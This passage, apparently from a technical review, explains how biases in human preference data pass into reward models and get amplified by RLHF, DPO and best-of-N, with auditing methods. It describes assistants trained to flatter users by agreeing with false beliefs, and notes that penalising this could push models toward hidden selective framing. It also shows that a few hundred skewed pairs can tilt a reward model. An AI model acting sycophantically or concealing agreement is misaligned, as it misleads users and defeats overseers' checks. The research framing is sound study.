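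If nobody recorded which group each annotator belongs to, several choices from the same person can help reveal the groups. Suppose people choose bullets half the time overall. If everyone is indifferent, about 25% will choose bullets in both of two comparisons, but if half always want bullets and half never do, 50% will. With only one choice per person, the two populations look identical. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mixture of types. Developers can use this method only if the dataset links each choice to an anonymous annotator ID.

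### How few skewed pairs are enough

Any of these methods can go wrong if only a few pairs contain information about an attribute. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this with bold type and lists in *From Lists to Emojis* (ACL 2025). They started with 71,600 pairs selected from UltraFeedback for clear differences in quality, and removed the examples that contained the format under test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

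They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on these mixtures and tested each format on 200 new pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
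| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, the researchers had added at most about 500 pairs. For lists, adding at most about 100 pairs raised the preference by 20 points. The standard error is up to 3.5 points, so the first increase for bold could be due to chance, but the later ones are too large for that.

A few pairs were enough because the rest of the data hardly contradicted them, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI". If the dataset had also contained 5,000 pairs that differed in bold type, with bold winning half of them, adding 500 pairs that favored bold would have raised its share of wins only from 50% to about 55%.

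Ordinary data usually contain some of this opposing evidence, but they can contain larger imbalances. In a set of about 50,000 Arena votes, 7.6% of the preferred answers used bold type, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. Some of that gap may exist because better answers use more bold type.

Removing every formatted answer does not reliably protect the reward model. The model trained without the added pairs still appeared to prefer bold slightly, and its data contained almost nothing to counteract a few skewed pairs. In another test, removing all pairs with bold type or lists cut the dataset by 57%. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

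## Training the model against the reward

In the bullet-point example, the reward model scores bulleted answers 0.41 points higher because annotators chose them 60% of the time. Although this difference is modest, training the assistant against the reward model can make it use bullets very often.

Suppose the reference model uses bullets in half of its answers. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of bullets (their probability divided by that of prose) by exp(η × 0.41). The 0.41 is the reward gap from the 60–40 split, so this factor equals 1.5 to the power η. When η is 1, the assistant uses bullets 60% of the time, the same share as in the data. When η is 5, the odds grow by a factor of 7.6, and the assistant uses bullets 88% of the time.

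The correct gap for these users was −0.20, which would have reduced bullets to 27% at the same η. The recruitment error therefore shifted the data by 15 percentage points and the assistant's behaviour by 61. Even 27% is well below the 45% of comparisons in which users choose bullets. Training amplifies errors in the reward, and makes majority preferences more extreme even when the reward is correct.

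Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but experiments show shifts in the same direction. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues used four reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO at an η of 10. Llama wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. Llama already used bold type and lists often, and all four trained versions used them more. One reward model was trained without any of the deliberately skewed pairs and had almost no preference for lists in matched pairs, so part of the increase may have occurred because better answers also tended to contain lists.

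The attribute can be as small as a turn of phrase. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that people who compare answers favour "rather than" constructions. All four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with such a clause than without it, although adding a different clause of the same length produced most of that increase.

### When training makes an attribute more common

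Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward makes an attribute more common. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorems about optimisation apply to any attribute. Let g be 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't. At the optimum, for a given prompt,

change in the attribute's share = Cov(g, exp(η × reward)) / Z

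The covariance is positive if the reference model's answers with the attribute have a higher average exp(η × reward) than those without it. Z, the average of exp(η × reward) over all the reference model's answers, is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the attribute becomes more or less common.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

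Here p is the share of answers with the attribute under the reference model, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(η × reward) among answers with and without it. In the bullet example, p is 0.5, M₁ is 7.6, M₀ is 1 and Z is 4.3. The share of answers with bullets rises by 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

When η is small, exp(η × reward) is close to 1 + η × reward, and the change is approximately

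η × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the attribute − mean reward without it)

Under weak optimisation, an attribute therefore spreads if the answers that have it score higher on average, whatever the reason for their higher scores.

#### How rare high scores can reverse the direction

Average rewards alone cannot predict the result of stronger optimisation, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees half the time. Answers that agree all score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 3, so their average is 0.15.

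When η is 1, agreement rises from 50% to 58% because agreeing answers score higher on average. When η is 2, it falls to 26% because the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else. The effect changes direction at an η of about 1.4. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score extremely high, strong optimisation can increase agreement even though corrections score higher on average.

#### The same result for best-of-N

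Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so Shapira and colleagues replace the exponential with a power of each answer's quantile U, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher:

change in the attribute's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In effect, selection multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the answer's percentile as a fraction. When N is 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, one at the 90th about 3 times as likely, and one at the median about 1/2,000 as likely. The attribute's share after selection therefore depends largely on its share among the very best answers.

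In the example with rare excellent corrections, best-of-4 raises agreement from 50% to 85%, but agreement falls to 67% when N is 16 and to 20% when N is 64. A test with a small N can therefore be a poor guide to results with a large N.

### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues then connect the reward gap to the annotators' choices. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in such a pair with probability P, the statistic is

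B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the data are unlimited, the fitted score gap in each pair equals log(P / (1 − P)). B then equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If B is positive, weak optimisation will increase agreement.

The average win rate can be misleading. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Annotators choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. The heavy losses of a few answers outweigh the narrow wins of the rest, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

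If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the fitted rewards can even have the opposite sign from B. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the difference in mean reward is −0.07. They also prove a limit on this problem:

difference in mean reward ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and both the real and the predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 2 percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

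B measures a preference for answers that agree with whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a political question. Balancing the opinions in the prompts would not remove this preference. Shapira and colleagues share the untested conjecture that B is larger when people judge answers to their own prompts.

### Measuring the tilt towards agreement

The theory does not establish how often real reward models favour agreement, so the team tested this with SycophancyEval, a public collection of factual questions posed by a simulated user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer by writing, "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user objects to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

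For each prompt, the researchers instructed the model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar for larger and smaller reward models.

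On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward favoured correction. A reward model can therefore encourage accuracy on most questions and agreement on many others. The exact share is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have made agreeing answers sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no clear error, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

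The team next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user's belief rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some correspondence was likely because the team used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers. But they had measured the tilt on answers that other models were instructed to write, and the test shows that it carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions.

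The same model also agreed more often after reinforcement learning than before it, across all the prompts. This is weaker evidence, since one pair of models can't show that the reward tilt caused the difference.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

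λ = max(0, (1/η) × log(M₁ / M₀))

The penalty is minimal in the sense that, of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, the penalized model is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 points above every correction, λ is 0.41. In the example with rare excellent corrections, λ is 0.33 when η is 1 and zero when η is 2, so a developer who changes η has to recalculate the penalty. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, and the researchers also describe a single value that keeps average agreement from rising.

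The penalty does not make the model more accurate than the reference model. If the reference model agrees with false claims half the time, a model trained with the penalty does too.

The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, such as a language-model judge or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.41 points higher, η is 5 and the detector catches 80% of them. Agreement then rises from 50% to 70%, compared with 88% without the penalty. Undetected agreement grows from a fifth of agreeing answers to about two-thirds. Training could therefore replace open agreement with selective framing and tacit endorsement, which are hard to detect. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

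### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the reward is correct but people disagree. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. If nothing keeps the assistant close to the reference model, it maximises its average reward by giving the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically disappear, "preference collapse".

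Limiting how far the model moves from the reference model softens this effect by an amount that depends on η. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimum gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when η is 10 and 98% of the time when η is 100. Both values are realistic, since *From Lists to Emojis* used 10 for DPO and started at 100 for reinforcement learning. However, training may not reach the optimum.

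The limit on movement also preserves the reference model's imbalances between equally rewarded answers, as in the earlier example of secular and religious replies. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model often assigned a far higher probability to one of two sampled answers, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This doesn't show that the reference model favored one view that strongly, because the probability of an exact text falls quickly with its length and the same view can be worded in many ways.

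Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only opposes it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the combination of the two, and the formula for the optimum supports this explanation. Compared with the actual split in people's preferences, a high η exaggerates the majority and a low η keeps too much of the reference model.

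Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. At the optimum, the model gives two answers in the same proportion as people choose them. A direct version made OPT-1.3B produce mostly meaningless text. A modified version, which applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

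In the bullet example, a model trained with preference matching would use bullets 60% of the time. This would keep the recruitment error but not amplify it. Preference matching suits matters of taste better than matters of fact, since an assistant shouldn't give a wrong answer 10% of the time just because 10% of annotators chose it.

### Typicality bias

Preference collapse can occur even when annotators' judgement is sound, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators add to the loss of variety through typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar and predictable text. They base this hypothesis on psychological research which found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read.

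To test it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The team used two base models, which had been through no preference training, to measure how predictable each answer was. They then estimated a weight α in the equation

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the reference model)

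The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a margin of 0.07. Raters therefore tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Some of this preference may be sound, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

If this reward goes into the formula for the optimum, the result is

trained model ∝ (reference model)^(1 + αη) × exp(η × true quality)

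Suppose the reference model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without typicality bias, training leaves this split unchanged. With α at 0.57 and η at 5, the exponent is 3.85 and the more familiar joke's share rises from 60% to 83%.

This calculation probably overstates the effect for longer texts. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a 100-token answer would be about 1.03 instead of 3.85, which would hardly change the split. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that this preference causes most of the loss of variety.

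Prompting may recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a method that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not explain the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse.

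Users who ask for one answer at a time still get little variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of separate calls.

### How much variety preference training removes

Models also lose variety before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The study generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

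| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained on reasoning examples from two models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained on examples from more sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the first two versions, training on example answers removed more variety than DPO did. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from those versions, but Instruct also had more variety left before DPO. GPT models judged some of the Instruct pairs, so its 23-point loss does not measure human preference for familiar text.

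RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, so in theory unlimited reward maximisation could have reduced its answers to a single one. It kept 93% of its variety, probably because training stopped long before that point and because many of its rewards were the same for all correct answers.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values. Those prompts have no answer key to separate errors from legitimate views, and the measurements don't show which views disappeared.

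*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found a similar order of events in short stories. The study measured each story's predictability with a model from another family. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9% more predictable than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 25% more predictable. After DPO, the figures were 7% and 24%, so preference training did not make the stories any more predictable. When the same models judged stories, training barely changed their preference for predictable ones. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use AI feedback, but the study covered only ten prompts and two families of small models.

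### Settings that change the outcome

A developer can limit amplification by lowering η, but this also limits the improvement training is meant to produce. The first reductions in η may sacrifice little of that improvement. Suppose accurate answers score 2 points higher than inaccurate ones, bullets add 0.41 points, and the reference model is accurate half the time and, independently, uses bullets half the time.

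| η | Accurate answers | Bulleted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes before η reaches 2, because a large score gap takes effect quickly. After that, accuracy has little room to improve, but the smaller score gap for bullets continues to change the model's behaviour. When a real quality has a larger gap than a bias, which isn't always the case, moderate optimisation keeps most of the benefit.

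Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely. An attribute found in 1% of answers can reach at most 15% under best-of-16, even if the reward model always selects it. Rejection sampling can exceed this limit by repeating the selection. If the developer trains the assistant on the selected answers and then selects from 16 new ones, the share can reach 92% in the second round.

Early stopping has a similar effect to a lower η, because the model has less time to move away from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias entirely, since the training target is still biased. It may also prevent more of the improvement than of the bias. *From Lists to Emojis* argues that models can change their formatting more easily than they can improve their content, so formatting habits may appear early in training.

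The effect of training also depends on the reference model's uncertainty. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly divided and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. With a gap of 0.41 and η at 5, agreement with a false claim rises from 50% to 88% if the model is evenly divided, but only from 1% to 7% if it nearly always gives the correct answer. Under stronger optimisation, with η at 10, the same 1% rises to 37%. Before training, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt that contains a false claim and find the prompts on which the model's answers are divided, since a small tilt in the reward will change its answers most on these prompts.

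## Testing a trained model for biases it took from the data

Developers usually test a reward model by holding out some of the preference data and measuring how often the model predicts the annotators' choices. In the bullet-point example, the biased model does better on this test. Annotators chose bullets in 60% of the pairs that differed only in format, so a reward model that always scores bullets higher predicts about 60% of such held-out pairs correctly. A model that always scores prose higher predicts only about 40% correctly, even though most users prefer prose.

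Accidents of data collection can raise the score in the same way. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and compared their predictions on pairs seen in training with those on new pairs. The reward models had learned to favour the style of the language models that people usually preferred, and on new pairs they did much worse when people had preferred the other answer to one from those models. A test set from the same collection contains answers from the same 21 models, so recognising their styles helps on that test but may not help in scoring a new assistant's answers.

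A model can also be accurate on average but less accurate for one group. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that predictions of new choices were worse for people with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave.

Using a language model to judge the assistant's answers doesn't solve the problem if the judge has the same bias. In one experiment, *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used a reward model to judge seven versions of an 8-billion-parameter assistant. The scores followed answer length almost exactly, from 4.9 for the version with the shortest answers to 6.7 for the one with the longest. The longer answers may also have been better, but we can't tell from the scores. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check it for the skew.

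Held-out data are more useful if the developer splits them by attribute. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers. They calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and for the remaining pairs. After DPO, the scores implied by a small model's probabilities were 12.6 points more accurate on the pairs with the larger difference in length. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was 9.5 points. Such a gap suggests that the model relies on length, but it does not prove a bias, because the longer answers may be better.

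### Why the choices alone cannot reveal a shared bias

This ambiguity remains however many choices a developer collects. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator k a bias b_k towards an attribute and add it to the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers differ only in that attribute, the annotator chooses the one that has it with probability

σ(w + b_k)

where w is what the attribute is really worth. If w rises by c and every annotator's bias falls by c, the sum stays the same, and so does the probability of every choice.

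In the running example, bullets win 60% of the time, which corresponds to a sum of 0.41. Treating the annotators as one group, at least three explanations fit:

| What bullets are worth | Bias towards bullets | Predicted share for bullets |
|---|---|---|
| +0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | +0.41 | 60% |
| −0.20 | +0.61 | 60% |

The last row is correct for these users because recruitment caused the error, but the 10,000 recorded choices provide no evidence for it over the other two rows.

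Annotator IDs make it possible to compare the biases of different annotators. Group X chooses bullets 70% of the time and group Y 20%, which are log-odds of +0.85 and −1.39. Group X therefore leans 2.23 further towards bullets than group Y, but the choices don't show which group, if either, values bullets correctly. Ferrara and colleagues proved that such differences can be recovered whenever shared comparisons link the annotators, directly or through others, and the answers in those comparisons differ in the attribute. In a simulation with 60 annotators, their estimates of individual bias correlated with the true values at 0.95 for one attribute and 0.98 for another. The correlations would be just as high if every estimate were wrong by the same amount, so they show only that the method recovers the differences between annotators.

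To find the common part, a developer needs information from outside the dataset:

- **Trusted judgements.** If a random sample of 400 users judged the format pairs, about 45% would choose bullets, with a standard error of 2.5 points. This would rule out 60% at a small fraction of the cost of the original data.
- **Factual correctness.** When a user makes a false claim, an answer key shows that agreeing with it has no value as information. Any bonus for agreement is then a bias. This doesn't help with matters of taste such as bullets.
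- **A stated target.** A developer can decide that an assistant which signs letters with invented names should use women's and men's names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative, since no quantity of preference data can make it.

Developers who do none of this can still compare the trained model with the reference model. That comparison shows what preference training changed, but it treats any bias the reference model already had as correct.

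### Listing the attributes

An audit begins with a list of suspected attributes, some of which belong on every list. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found long-known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position.

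If the preference data are available, software can suggest further attributes to test. Movva and colleagues used a three-step method to compare PRISM with Community Alignment. First, the method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Second, one language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, and another checks the description against 300 other pairs. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

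The researchers applied the method to votes from Arena and found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the examples they read, the refusals were often correct and the winning answers unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Guessing would give 25%. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%. This is good evidence that the method had identified the votes responsible for the low score.

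The method also shows why a developer who merges datasets should audit each one separately. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in Anthropic's data. Even within one dataset, an average can hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

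An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has a language model propose readable principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the older method's 50. The older method also missed the Arena users' preference for unsafe answers, but it tended to find broader principles, some of which added information that the newer features lacked.

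These descriptions are leads for an auditor to investigate, because a feature that correlates with winning may not cause it. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the method would probably miss a tendency to reward confident mistakes in arithmetic.

### Building counterfactual pairs

Auditors usually build counterfactual pairs by having a language model rewrite an existing answer to change one attribute. If they compare the original with the rewrite, any other change the rewriter made, such as correcting an error, looks like an effect of that attribute.

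*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses two rewrites to separate the effect of the feature being tested from the effects of rewriting. To test for a bias toward lists, for example, the auditor has a model turn a prose answer into a list and then turn that list back into prose. The auditor compares the list with the second prose version. Both have been through the rewriter, so the other changes it makes should largely cancel out.

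Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead used three rewriters from different companies, assuming that their side effects would differ. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. On 512 varied prompts, adding a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 points, well within the margin of error. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30 points, enough for a Bradley-Terry model to predict that the version with the list would be preferred 91% of the time. This need not be a bias, since people may well want lists in how-to guides, but an auditor who used only the varied prompts would have missed the effect.

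The test should also run in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then added the behaviour named in the explanation to the losing answer and removed it from the winning one. The scores moved as expected in both tests 35–38% of the time for GPT-4o's explanations and 38–48% of the time for explanations from models trained specifically for this task. Some of the failures may be due to poor rewriting, but a plausible explanation of a reward model's choice is evidently weak evidence until someone tests it.

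Some prompts in the audit should explicitly ask for the attribute. A reward model that ignored formatting would pass a test for bias toward bullets, but it would fail to favor a list when the user asked for one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests for this kind of failure with prompts that call for different kinds of answers, and checks whether the reward model gives the highest score to the answer that fits each prompt.

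### Comparing the reward model with people

Even a strong preference in a reward model is not a bias if people share it for good reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected new human judgements for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They prepared 100 pairs of responses for each attribute, using GPT-4o to strengthen the attribute in one response of each pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Prolific participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged every attribute except vagueness. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, so those judgements are less independent.

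The team tested four open reward models trained on the same collection of public preference data. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Across the five attributes, having more of the attribute had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked.

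The gap between reward models and people varied widely by attribute. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The jargon result would have looked harmless without the human judgements, because a reward model that picks jargon about half the time seems neutral. The gap was small for list structure. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it roughly as often, and disagreement was only 12.6%.

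For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. Much of this disagreement could be noise in the human judgements. The study measured agreement among the three annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure, and the annotators averaged 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length. For these two attributes, a majority vote on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer. The overall shares are more reliable because noise averages out over 100 pairs, and for length they still show a large difference between people and the reward models.

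The researchers looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The new participants clearly disliked jargon added to an otherwise similar answer, so jargon's small advantage in the training data may be due to a confounder such as expertise.

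Language models would have been a poor substitute for the participants. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and they chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to compare their choices with people's before relying on them.

#### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the biases. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer annotators had rejected. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples, to teach them that the attribute does not make an answer better. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

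The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
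| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The added pairs always put the attribute in the losing answer, so they also pushed the reward models away from lists and agreement, which the models had not favoured more than people did. The models' disagreement with people on both attributes rose slightly, though the increases could be due to chance. A developer who measures human preferences first can leave such attributes out of the added pairs.

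The reward models' average scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed after retraining. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining did little harm to general quality. A developer who relied on RewardBench would therefore not have noticed the biases or their partial removal.

### Testing for demographic cues

For some attributes, an auditor can decide what the correct result is without collecting human judgments. If two answers differ only in the writer's stated gender or race, a reward model should normally give them the same score.

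Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for biases learned from preference data in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by putting short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers. Their main example is a reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes showing which of two comments readers preferred. It correctly predicted 79% of held-out preferences, close to the best published result of about 81%.

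One test gave the reward model the same answer twice with different statements in front:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman" against no statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man" against no statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman" against "I am a man" | 90.5% |
| "I am black" against "I am white" | 79.4% |

The other test added statements before two different answers and measured whether the reward model still picked the better one. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when "I am a woman" came before the worse answer and nothing came before the better one. In a similar reward model trained on questions about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when "I am a man" came before the better answer and "I am a woman" came before the worse one.

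The training data probably caused most of these biases. The underlying language models had different leanings before they were trained on preference data. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to favour "black" over the other racial statements. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, in which a model wrote the answers, generally preferred no gender statement.

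The Reddit results partly reflect a preference for personal statements, since even "I am a man" nearly always beat no statement. The comparison between "woman" and "man" is better evidence of a demographic preference. But an assistant would rarely begin an answer with such a statement, and Kumar and colleagues present the statements as a diagnostic tool. Their results show that a reward model can learn to respond to demographic cues while predicting held-out choices well, but they are weaker evidence of how an assistant would treat its users. To test that more directly, an auditor could put the cue in the user's message, keep both answers unchanged, and check whether their ranking changes when it shouldn't.

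### Testing the assistant's own answers

A bias in the reward model affects users only if it changes what the assistant writes. The auditor should give the reference model and the trained assistant the same prompts and count how often each attribute appears in each model's responses. To test for agreement with false claims, the auditor can ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong guess from the user, and count how often the guess changes the answer.

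Ferrara and colleagues compared models before and after preference training while developing a training method that corrects for annotator bias. In one experiment, simulated annotators favoured answers signed with a woman's name. The small reference model signed with women's names 50% of the time, which rose to 96% after DPO. The researchers took these figures directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each name, which avoids the sampling error of counting names in written answers.

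Results with MultiPref's human annotators show why an auditor should test both the reward and the output. Among pairs that differed in length, annotators chose the longer answer 73% of the time. They favoured Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, equally often. DPO clearly lengthened the small model's answers, by 96 tokens on average. But the share of its answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, within the margin of error, and the larger model's share barely changed.

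Both models had probably learned the annotators' preference for Markdown without showing much of it in their answers. The scores implied by their probabilities predicted choices almost 7 points more accurately on pairs that differed in Markdown. A developer who only counted the answers with Markdown might miss this and conclude that the preference had disappeared. Stronger optimisation could make it more visible. The test was also too small to detect a modest change. With 300 prompts, the difference between two independent shares near 60% has a standard error of about 4 points.

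The auditor must also avoid mistaking one change for another. Short answers contain less Markdown, so a model could have a lower Markdown rate just because its answers are shorter. Ferrara and colleagues therefore adjusted the Markdown rates for answer length, using the reference model's length distribution.

### Searching for attributes nobody listed

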